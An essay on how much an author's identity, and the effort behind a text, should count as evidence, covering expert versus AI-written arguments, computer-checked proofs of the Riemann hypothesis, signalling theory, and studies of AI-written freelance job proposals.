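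Yudkowsky argued that someone who already has the arguments for a claim doesn't need to know whether an expert believes it. He used the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it, so an expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist.

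Yudkowsky added that nobody can completely ignore authority in practice. An expert is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, so if she mentions none, there is less likely to be any. Judging the strength of a step in an argument can also take decades of experience that the reader lacks. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself, although he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

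### What a reader knows after finding no flaw

A made-up example shows how much the author can still matter after a careful reading. Suppose that half of experts' arguments are sound but only a fifth of machines' arguments are, and that a reader never objects to a sound argument and catches 60% of the flawed ones.

Of 100 expert arguments, 50 are sound and 50 are flawed. The reader catches 30 of the flawed ones and misses 20, so 50 of the remaining 70 are sound, or 71%. Of 100 machine arguments, 20 are sound and 80 are flawed. The reader catches 48 of the flawed ones and misses 32, so 20 of the remaining 52 are sound, or 38%. In general, if a source's arguments are sound with probability p and the reader catches a share c of the flawed ones, the chance that a remaining argument is sound is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

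| Source | Chance of soundness before reading | After finding no flaw, catching 60% | After finding no flaw, catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Machine | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Better machine | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.998 |

For the reader who catches 99% of flawed arguments, it hardly matters whether the expert or the first machine wrote the text, because after the reading both arguments are very likely to be sound. The text hasn't screened off the author, though. The odds that the argument is sound are four times as high for the expert both before the reading and after it, when they are 100 to 1 for the expert and 25 to 1 for the machine. An engineer who plans to build a bridge on the conclusion may still care whether the risk of error is 1% or 4%.

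The example assumes that flaws are equally easy to catch in both kinds of text, which may not be true. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which the philosopher Patrick Lin quoted in the discussion at Daily Nous, warns that automated techniques can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. If the reader catches only 40% of the first machine's flawed arguments, the chance that an argument is sound after passing the reader's check falls from 0.38 to 0.29.

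Nothing in the calculation favours humans as such. If machines' arguments are sound more often than experts', as in the last row of the table, learning that a human wrote the argument becomes a reason to read it more carefully.

### Evidence about evidence

Schwitzgebel, who doubts that people who sign a model's draft notice everything in it, also thinks that an expert's authorship is useful evidence. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time, and outside their own field they can't follow every nuance. They have to decide what to read, when to look up a source instead of trusting the author, and how far to let the author's habits of thought influence their own. To make these decisions, he says, they need evidence of how good the evidence in a text is. He compares the author's name with a journal's, from which readers can infer that several experts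 thought the paper met a high standard.

Schwitzgebel says that this holds even if an expert and a model produce exactly the same text. The two arguments are equally good, but a reader who has only one copy and can't tell how good it is learns something from knowing that an expert wrote it. The expert's name is evidence about the argument itself, so if the reader had both copies and knew they were identical, it would count equally in favour of the model's copy.

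Authorship is also evidence of an argument's soundness for someone who hasn't read it yet. In the example, a reader with time for ten papers would get about five sound arguments by choosing the experts' papers and two by choosing the first machine's. Lin defends skipping AI-assisted writing for a similar reason. He has far too much to read, and people can now use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. But this policy can exclude most of the sound arguments. If experts write 100 papers and machines write 1,000 at the same rates of soundness, the machines' papers contain 200 sound arguments and the experts' contain 50.

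A commenter called Meme described reading a text differently depending on its author. Meme had given Claude a half-written paper to continue and sometimes found the reasoning in the result hard to follow. Meme had nearly always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and would be worth the effort of working out, but didn't have that confidence in Claude's text. Readers have to decide whether to make that effort before they understand the passage, so they can't yet judge from the passage itself whether the effort is worthwhile.

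The weakest part of Schwitzgebel's argument is his premise that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". Another commenter said that both "differently" and "better" were open to challenge. Whether the premise is true depends on the subject and the year. It is also hard to test in philosophy, where, as Lin notes, people usually can't check an answer as they can in mathematics. When readers can't check answers, they have more reason to rely on an author's name, but it is also harder for them to learn which authors to trust.

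Schwitzgebel wants journals to reject AI-written papers. Dale Miller replied that human authorship helps him decide whether to read an unknown paper he finds online, but that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence in a paper's favour that the author hardly matters. A commenter called Grumpy Logician objected that the author still matters a lot after publication, because even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality and the author has usually thought about the topic more than any reviewer. Miller agreed that he would rather read someone he respects, but said he wasn't sure how much he should prefer an unknown human to an AI.

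Miller's reply works for readers of the journal, but the journal's reviewers have to judge the paper before its publication can serve as evidence about it. If they catch only 60% of flawed arguments, they have the same reason as the reader in the example to want to know who wrote it.

### A proof that computers can check

In the same discussion, Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Kris Rhodes answered that a proof would be worth reading, but a computer's mere claim to have one would not.

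On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) points out that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Maier gives two reasons to take this one more seriously: Alpöge was a serious number theorist, and a computer could check the code. At that stage, the author's name was useful because checking such a long proof takes a lot of computing power. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile an earlier 13-million-line proof from Anthropic, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

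Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had explained what such a check involves in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone must confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one people care about, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a fault in Lean. The statement itself can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

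The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ran these tests on Alpöge's code within a day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

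Once a proof has passed checks like these, its author is irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. Suppose only one in 10,000 claimed proofs of the hypothesis is correct, and the checks together would pass one flawed proof in a billion. A proof that passes is then about 99.999% likely to be correct. Someone might start from one in 100 for a respected number theorist, but that changes only the later decimal places. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation in *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met.

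On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that an expert had been reading for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within hours, other readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned, so this was hardly a fair test of human against AI work. Still, anyone who chose between this proof and the one Alpöge announced by asking which had a human author would have trusted the wrong one.

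Who or what produced a proof can still affect which checks it needs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that passed Lean because of a bug. The developers have since fixed it. The disproof also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. People seldom need to guard against a mathematician's proof getting through two unrelated bugs, but Buzzard advises running all the tests on AI-generated code.

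### What the check leaves open

Buzzard also said of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about fluids that people could read came first, and the Riemann proof came last. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to talk to would help mathematicians.

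That work has begun. Five days after the announcement, Claude and a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three companies' AI systems. It still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, so Alpöge's code doesn't qualify. They are right that mathematicians want more than confirmation that a theorem is true. But under their definition, the same code could become a proof when somebody wrote a good explanation of it, even though its logic would not have changed. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem and that people don't yet understand the proof.

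A proof can be correct and still not be worth studying. Kenny Easwaran reported at Daily Nous that someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI told him they had generated about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, and many of the others were apparently just badly written. This is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show that a paper's worth depends on its author. A clearly written paper with reusable ideas would be worth studying whoever produced it, and a reader can tell that it is clear by reading it. But a reader choosing among a thousand unread papers again needs some other guide.

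### How far readers follow a name

In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as nuclear submarines. They attributed the same article to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted one for others. The sources for the submarine article were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, but changed their opinions more when they trusted the source. A month later, most of that difference had disappeared.

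It was reasonable to trust Oppenheimer more than *Pravda* about submarines. The students' later change of opinion is harder to defend, because they had learned nothing new about either source. They seem to have remembered the claims better than their doubts about them. This supports Schwitzgebel's concern about whose thinking readers absorb, since a reader who means to discount a text may later forget to do so.

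Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects peer review. They used a finance paper by two of the team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. The invitation sent to potential reviewers named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. At the time, Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. They all reviewed the same paper, so the text can't explain the gap. But the groups may have differed slightly, because people chose whether to review after seeing the invitation, and more of them accepted when it named Smith.

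A large gap doesn't prove that the reviewers were irrational. In the earlier example, a reader who uses the name correctly but catches only 60% of flawed arguments ends up with a confidence of 0.71 in an argument from one source and 0.38 in the same argument from the other. If famous economists really do write better papers, and reviewers miss many flaws, someone deciding whether to believe a paper should give the name some weight.

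A reviewer's job, however, is to tell the editor what a close reading of the paper shows. Suppose a famous name multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 4, and a reading that finds no flaw multiplies them by 2.5. An editor who knows both should multiply the odds by 10. If the reviewer has already allowed for the name and the editor allows for it again, the editor ends up multiplying the odds by 40. So a reviewer who allows for the name can mislead the editor, even though it would be sensible for an ordinary reader to do the same.

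Readers are biased when they give an author's name more weight than the author's record supports, or let it excuse a flaw they have found. The name should also count for less the more thoroughly they have checked the work. Even an accurate record can become misleading over time. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work (quoted by Huber and colleagues in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*). If reviewers accept papers because of an author's name, and those papers then add to the author's reputation, that reputation partly reflects earlier reviewers' deference.

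Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent this. Eli Alshanetsky, replying to Schwitzgebel, agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence but argued that requiring human authorship would make anonymous review impossible. Editors would have no public way to verify who wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' promises or on their own sense of what sounds human. Authors would need either a reputation for honesty or a style that editors happened to recognise as human. Rules against plagiarism don't have this problem, because an editor can find the original text and compare the two.

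Jessie Ewesmont answered that journals could reject the clear cases, give other authors the benefit of the doubt, and discourage some people from submitting AI-written papers. That would probably keep out the most careless submissions. But an author who edited a model's draft well and lied about it would get through, while one who admitted it would be rejected. Reviewers therefore still couldn't treat acceptance as good evidence that a human expert wrote the paper.

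## How can effort in writing carry information?

An author who wants to get round a ban on AI-written papers can tell the editor "I wrote every word of this myself." Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because sending them takes almost no effort whether or not they are true. Before language models, a long and careful paper was harder to fake, since few people would have gone to the trouble of writing one without knowing the subject.

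### When talk is enough

Cheap talk, which takes no effort to produce, can often convey information. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that wants to give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job, depending on her ability, which only she knows. Suppose Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if she were more able, and miserable in the demanding one if she were less able. The wrong job would then harm both her and Rayco, so Rayco can believe what she says about her ability.

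Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work. Sally now wants that job and will claim to be capable whether or not she is, so her claim gives Rayco no information. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco loses more by overestimating her than by underestimating her, so it offers her the undemanding job. If Sally is in fact capable, she and Rayco are both worse off than they would be if Rayco could believe her.

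When interests conflict only slightly, vague claims can be credible even though precise ones can't. Farrell and Rabin explain this using a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. As a made-up example, suppose applicants' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each applicant wants an employer to think she is 10 points better than she is, but no more, because a higher rating would get her work she couldn't do. If employers believed exact scores, everyone would add 10. If employers then subtracted 10, everyone would add 20.

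But suppose employers listen only for "strong" or "weak", and take "strong" to mean a score of about 65 and "weak" about 15. An applicant with a score of 25 wants to pass for 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she says "weak". An applicant with a score of 35 wants to pass for 45, which is closer to 65, so she says "strong". Applicants below 30 say "weak", those above 30 say "strong", and the employers' guesses are right on average.

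People also lie less than these models predict, as Farrell and Rabin point out, so a bare claim often gives listeners some information even when the speaker would gain by lying.

### Letters that only some people would write

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how an action can be informative when talk isn't. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

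Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and leave her with 0.5, so she takes the 1 instead. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, which leaves her with 1.25, so she gets it. Only the more productive workers get educated, so employers are right to pay them more, even if the courses taught them nothing. The signal *separates* the two groups, as it would with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice. The signal would then *pool* them, and employers would learn nothing from it.

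A letter can work in the same way. Suppose people write to a busy engineer for advice, and a reply is worth 10 units of time and effort to each of them. She answers only letters that show a good grasp of her work. Writing such a letter takes an informed person 4 units, but it would take an uninformed person 14, because he would have to study her work first. The informed person gains 6 by writing and the uninformed one would lose 4, so only informed people write. The engineer can therefore trust that whoever sent a good letter knows the subject.

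If a language model cuts the effort of writing a good letter to 1 for both informed and uninformed writers, everyone gains 9 by writing one. Everyone therefore writes, and a good letter no longer shows who is informed. Asking for better letters won't help if the model makes those just as easy for everyone.

If the model instead halves the effort, to 2 for informed writers and 7 for uninformed ones, meeting the old standard becomes worthwhile for everyone when a reply is worth 10. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) explains that the signal still keeps some of its power. If a reply were worth only 5, the old letter would still separate the two groups, because uninformed writers wouldn't put in 7 to get it. When a reply is worth 10, the engineer has to set a more demanding standard to separate them. The table assumes that the effort a letter takes rises in proportion to how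 demanding the standard is.

| Cost to the informed | Cost to the uninformed | Who writes at the old standard | Standard that deters the uninformed | What it costs the informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | Only the informed | The old one | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone | None | – |
| 2 | 7 | Everyone | About 1.43 times the old one | About 2.9 |
| 3 | 5 | Everyone | Just over twice the old one | Just over 6 |

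In the last row, the model helps uninformed writers far more than informed ones. The engineer can still tell the two groups apart, but informed writers now spend more than they did before the model existed. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that AI assistance can make people worse off overall in this way, even when signals still fully reveal who is able. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) similarly finds that when less able workers can buy AI output, the most able may have to work harder than before.

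*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* concludes that access to AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with those of non-experts. So the fact that AI has made writing easier isn't enough to tell whether good writing still shows ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulate an online labour market in the worst case, where written applications show nothing at all.

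Even before language models, the signal missed some informed people. An informed engineer with poor English might have needed 12 units of effort to write a good letter, and wouldn't have written one for a reply worth 10. The letters separated people who found them easy to write from people who didn't, and how easy they were to write depended on fluency as well as knowledge.

### The same cost, but a different benefit

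People can also differ in how much they gain from a response. Suppose a long personal letter takes anyone 8 units of effort to write, and keeping up the friendship is worth 12 units of effort to one person and 5 to another. The first gains 4 by writing, while the second would lose 3 and so doesn't write. The recipient of a letter can infer that the sender values the friendship at more than 8, which is at least part of what people mean by caring about it.

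Biologists have used the same reasoning to explain why parent birds can trust their chicks' begging. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) discusses a model in which the noise may attract predators whether or not the chick is hungry, but food is worth more to a hungry chick.

If a language model reduces the effort of writing the letter to 1, both people write. Halving the effort to 4 has the same effect, because even the less interested person then gains 1. To tell them apart, the recipient needs something that takes between 5 and 12 units of effort, such as a long train journey to visit.

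Mollick (2024) similarly argues that a professor has to think about the student and the job to write a good letter of recommendation, and that the time this takes is part of what the letter conveys. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that attention works well as a signal because each person has only one brain and can't get more attention. Before language models, the main way around this limit was to pay somebody else to do the thinking.

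A letter that took effort to write shows that the sender wants something from the relationship, but not why. A fraudster who expects to take 12 from the recipient's savings will also put 8 worth of effort into a letter. A short reply or no reply doesn't prove indifference, because someone with a new baby may value the friendship at 12 but have to give up 15 to spend an evening writing.

### Proving what you know

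Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term *mental proof* for an observable action that certifies something unobservable about the performer's mind. People rely on mental proofs most when they have no other grounds for trust, for example when they have just met or a claim is hard to check. Costly signals are one kind of mental proof. Another is *proof of knowledge*, which means showing that you know something by doing what would be very hard without knowing it.

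The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied such proofs formally in 1985. A good test has to let people who have the knowledge convince the examiner, and give people who lack it almost no chance of doing so. In a common illustration, a colour-blind examiner shows someone two balls that differ only in colour. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A person who can see the colours always answers correctly. A bluffer has a one in two chance each time, so his chance of getting through twenty rounds is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the examiner can be confident that the other person sees a difference, though she still can't see it herself.

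A text can also show what its writer knows. Suppose the friend's condolence note adds that the father made every beginner capsize on purpose before he let them steer. If the daughter remembers him doing this to her, she has good evidence that the friend learned from him or has talked to someone who did. This evidence doesn't depend on effort. The sentence might have taken the friend ten seconds to write, but someone who didn't know how the father taught would have found it very hard to come up with.

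A language model given only "condolences, father, sailing" could hardly have produced that detail. But if the letter had needed to show knowledge of how boats work, the model could have supplied the facts, because its training text is full of them. Language models therefore weaken proofs of public knowledge, such as technical expertise, more than proofs of private knowledge.

Asking the writer questions makes the test stronger, because a writer can leave out of a text whatever she doesn't understand. Wojtowicz and DeDeo quote Goldwasser and colleagues' remark that without interaction, "one has to answer in advance all possible questions". An examiner can follow up a vague answer and keep asking until the writer no longer knows the answer.

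Questioning a person tests them only if they have to answer without help. Nelson (2026) reports in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that some contributors to the programming language Rust paste reviewers' comments into a language model and then paste its answers back. Reviewers who question such a contributor in writing are mostly testing the model. They would learn much more about the contributor by asking the same questions in person.

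Many messages combine both kinds of mental proof. An apology, for example, can show that the writer understands the harm and cared enough to think about it.

### Should writing cost more than reading?

Because letters take effort to write, the engineer gets fewer of them, which protects her attention. The computer company Oxide, in its guidance to staff on language models, describes a social contract in which the writer has worked harder than the reader. As Meme noticed with Claude's writing, readers have less reason to work through a hard passage if the person who sent it may not understand it either.

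Suppose a manager sends a 3,000-word memo to 40 people, who each take 12 minutes to read it, or eight hours in total. If the memo took her a day to write, she had good reason to ask whether it was worth sending and whether a paragraph would do. If a model wrote it in a minute, almost all the time spent on the memo is her colleagues', and she may not notice.

The Rust project has this problem on a large scale. Nelson explains that a polished, well-tested contribution used to show that somebody had put time into it and understood it. Reviewers were reluctant to reject such work, and treated it as a sign that the contributor wanted to join the community and would be worth mentoring. They can no longer infer any of this from polish. In August 2026 the project had 1,281 proposed changes waiting, and it was already short of reviewers before language models. Much of a reviewer's work is deciding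 whether a change is a good idea at all, which is no quicker when the code is easier to write.

*When Fluency Is Free* argues that fluent prose used to be a weak sign that someone had tried to write something meaningful. Without that sign, readers who can't evaluate everything may turn to authors they already know, which makes it harder for unknown writers to find an audience. It also reports that reply rates to unsolicited emails fell from about 8.5% in 2019 to 3.43% in 2026. But the 2026 figure comes from an email marketing company, and reply rates could have fallen simply because people receive more email.

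Wojtowicz and DeDeo have a similar worry about students in countries without trusted qualifications. A thoughtful email to a professor used to be one of the few ways such a student could show ability, whereas a student at a famous university can rely on the university's name.

*The Problem With AI-Assisted Writing* compares the difficulty of writing to *proof of work* in cryptography, in which a computer shows that it has done some calculation. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed using it against junk mail, by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. A ten-second puzzle would hardly bother someone sending one message, but a million messages would take a single computer 116 days. This would protect readers' attention, but it would show only that a computer had been running, whereas the work of writing also used to show something about the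 writer's mind.

The rule that writing should take more effort than reading is too strict if taken literally. Readers of a popular novel together spend far more time on it than its author did, and nobody objects. It also doesn't matter whether instructions were hard to write. Oxide makes an exception for technical documentation and similar text, which it calls operational writing, because readers mainly want it to be correct.

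*The social contract of writing* observes that readers get angry about machine-written text even when it is correct and properly researched. Their anger makes sense if they had to read the whole text to find out whether it was any good. It is harder to justify if the text gave them what they needed, since reading it would have taken just as long if a person had spent a week writing it.

### Effort that improves the writing

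In Spence's model, education can be useless and still work as a signal. Similarly, a peacock's large tail takes a lot of energy to grow and carry, so it is a sign of good genes, but it doesn't make the bird healthier. Such signals can be wasteful. If Spence's two groups are equal in size and nobody can get an education, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. When education separates the groups, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones are left with less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups would be better off without the signal.

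The work of writing can improve the thinking behind a text, so unlike the peacock's tail, it may be worth keeping even if people find an easier way to show the same thing. The surveyor who writes her own letter, for example, remembers the leaning chimney. *The Problem With AI-Assisted Writing* points out that it is hard to write about an idea you don't fully understand. The difficulty can therefore show writers where they need to think more, and a fluent draft from a model may hide that difficulty.

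If the reader already knew for certain that the writer was able and sincere, effort that is only a sign would be pointless. The surveyor's effort would still matter, because it also improves the letter.

A reader who can judge a text well has less need to know about the effort that improved it, because the improvement is visible in the text. Writing also trains the writer, which a reader can't see from the text, and a university that replaced essays with oral exams would need another way to provide that training. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, effort is both a signal and a form of training. When AI is abundant and workers can sell output as well as buy it, the signal no longer depends on effort, and everyone puts too little work into building skills.

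Effort improves a text when it goes into thinking rather than typing. An hour spent arguing with a language model about a draft may improve it more than an hour of adjusting commas.

### Honesty without hard work

Lachmann and colleagues argue that honest signals don't have to be costly, even between parties whose interests conflict, because the cost of lying can keep them honest. They imagine an animal that can advertise any quality up to its true quality at no cost but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then signals truthfully, at no cost to itself.

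A large black bib on a male sparrow advertises fighting ability. It takes few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. A peahen can't test a male's genes this way, because their quality shows only later, in the offspring. Lachmann and colleagues think this is why a peacock's tail must take a lot of resources to grow and a sparrow's bib doesn't have to.

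Among people, words that take little effort to produce can still be credible if listeners punish lies. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles to the gallon. If he says it gets 30, the buyer may sue him or warn other people. If he says it gets 10, the buyer is unlikely to mind, although the claim is just as false. Listeners punish the lies that harm them, which is enough to keep dealers from exaggerating.

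The same reasoning applies to the engineer's letters when a model has reduced the effort of writing to 1. Suppose she has an even chance of catching a bluffer, and he loses 20 if caught because she tells her colleagues. He can expect to lose 1 by writing (10 − 1 − ½ × 20), so he doesn't write. An informed writer gains 9, more than when letters had to be hard to write. Readers can therefore still trust letters that take little effort to write if the senders are held accountable for them.

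This shows that honesty doesn't require effort, but punishment works only under certain conditions. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to keep using costly signals in one-off dealings, for claims that nobody can verify, and when the gain from lying would exceed the likely penalty. The surveyor's buyers can send someone up a ladder to look at the tiles, but the daughter can't check whether the friend still thinks about the day on the water, so the threat of punishment does little to make that sentence credible.

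Lachmann and colleagues show that punishment can also harm honest signallers, because receivers sometimes misread a signal and punish it by mistake. A writer who does all her own work is harmed in this way if readers wrongly accuse her of using a model.

### Hard work and truth

In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can use a compass and straightedge to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Amateurs have kept producing long, painstaking constructions. The effort they put in is good evidence that they believe in their constructions, but not that the constructions are correct.

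Wojtowicz and DeDeo recognise this limit, writing that mental proofs can directly certify only facts about the prover's own mind. They suggest that this helps explain why conspiracy theorists develop such elaborate jargon. Learning the jargon takes much effort, so people who use it well show one another that they are devoted to the cause. If many unconnected people do this, an observer can also infer that the belief is common, but not that the conspiracy is more likely to be real.

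Effort is indirect evidence of truth if the work deters careless people who would make more mistakes, or if it uncovers errors. A surveyor who spends a whole day in a house will probably find faults that she would have missed in an hour. But another ten years of work wouldn't help someone square the circle, because it is impossible.

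## Does a well-written application still reveal an able applicant?

Job applications are a good test of whether effort in writing reveals ability, because employers later see how well the person they hire does the work. On Freelancer.com, employers post descriptions of small digital jobs, and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and an asking price, called a bid. The employer has almost never worked with any of the applicants before. The platform records when each applicant opened the job post, what they wrote, whom the employer chose and how the employer rated the work.

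Galdin and Silbert used these records to study about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, some before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and some after.

### Two minutes of work

Galdin and Silbert measured how closely a proposal engaged with the job by having a language model score it from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if the applicant had sent an almost identical one elsewhere. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. Galdin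 and Silbert measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers seem to have valued tailoring rather than general quality. When Galdin and Silbert separated the questions about each, they found no clear sign that employers would pay more for the latter.

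Employers had good reason to look for tailoring. Each applicant tended to score higher on the applications she spent longer on, and among applicants who were hired, those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert allowed for time spent on the application, the link between score and rating shrank by about 41%.

By the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued a score one standard deviation higher only about as much as a bid $15 lower, and the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The time an applicant spent still predicted one, but employers can't see that time, and the score had become a poor guide to it. Among proposals that people wrote with the platform's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower on average. Scores varied more than before, but the differences had become less informative to employers.

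The old signal took surprisingly little work. Of the applications from before ChatGPT that Galdin and Silbert could time, 77.5% took less than two minutes, and half took less than about 42 seconds. Even two minutes can deter people who apply for many jobs. A typical job drew about 29 applications, so an average applicant could expect to win at most one in 29, and two extra minutes on each would add up to about an hour of writing for every job won. Someone bidding on everything might well have preferred to paste in the same text each time. But as Galdin and Silbert point out, a language model only had to replace those two minutes of work to disrupt the signal.

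### A simulated market without written signals

If proposals reveal less, employers may hire less able people. The platform's records can't show this directly because they contain no measure of ability. Galdin and Silbert therefore inferred ability from behaviour, using a model built on Spence's idea that abler people find it easier to send a good signal. If two applicants would gain equally from spending another minute on a proposal, the model treats the one who spends longer as abler.

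They then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if proposals took no effort to write and revealed nothing about the applicants. Employers could judge applicants only by price, reputation and other facts about them. The simulated employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

This is partly because more able applicants also tended to need more money to take a job. When they could no longer show that they were worth it, cheaper applicants undercut them. Applicants who were among both the most able and the most expensive lost the most, and employers hired them 24% less often. Those among both the least able and the most expensive gained the most in percentage terms, 39%, though employers still seldom hired them.

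Wages fell by 5% in the simulation. Workers' surplus, which is their pay minus the cost of applying and doing the job, fell by 4%. Employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, because lower wages more than offset weaker hires. Total surplus fell by 1%, a small change compared with the change in who got the work.

These figures all come from a model's counterfactual, and nobody has observed such changes on the platform. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, reports the 19% and 14% as things that happened after language models arrived. But Galdin and Silbert estimated the model only on applications from before ChatGPT. They also assumed that proposals had become useless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave some weight to better-tailored proposals. The average winning bid did fall from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after, close to the simulated drop. However, applications per job more than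 doubled over the same period, and the extra competition could have lowered prices by itself.

The result also depends on what counts as ability in the model. A person might spend longer on proposals because she has little other work, and the model could count this as skill. The link between time spent and five-star ratings suggests that the measure captures some real ability, but it doesn't show that the model ranks people correctly.

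### What employers did when the letters improved

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform before and after it introduced its AI tool. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. The company hadn't announced it in advance, and only people on the more expensive membership plans could use it, so Cui and colleagues could compare how proposals changed for workers with and without the button. They had data on 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023.

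They measured tailoring from 0 to 1 by how much a proposal and a job post shared distinctive words. This is easier to calculate than Galdin and Silbert's score but also easier to inflate. When one client wanted a website section that scrolled sideways, a worker who used the button sent a proposal that began by repeating the request almost word for word. It scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the tool among workers who later got access.

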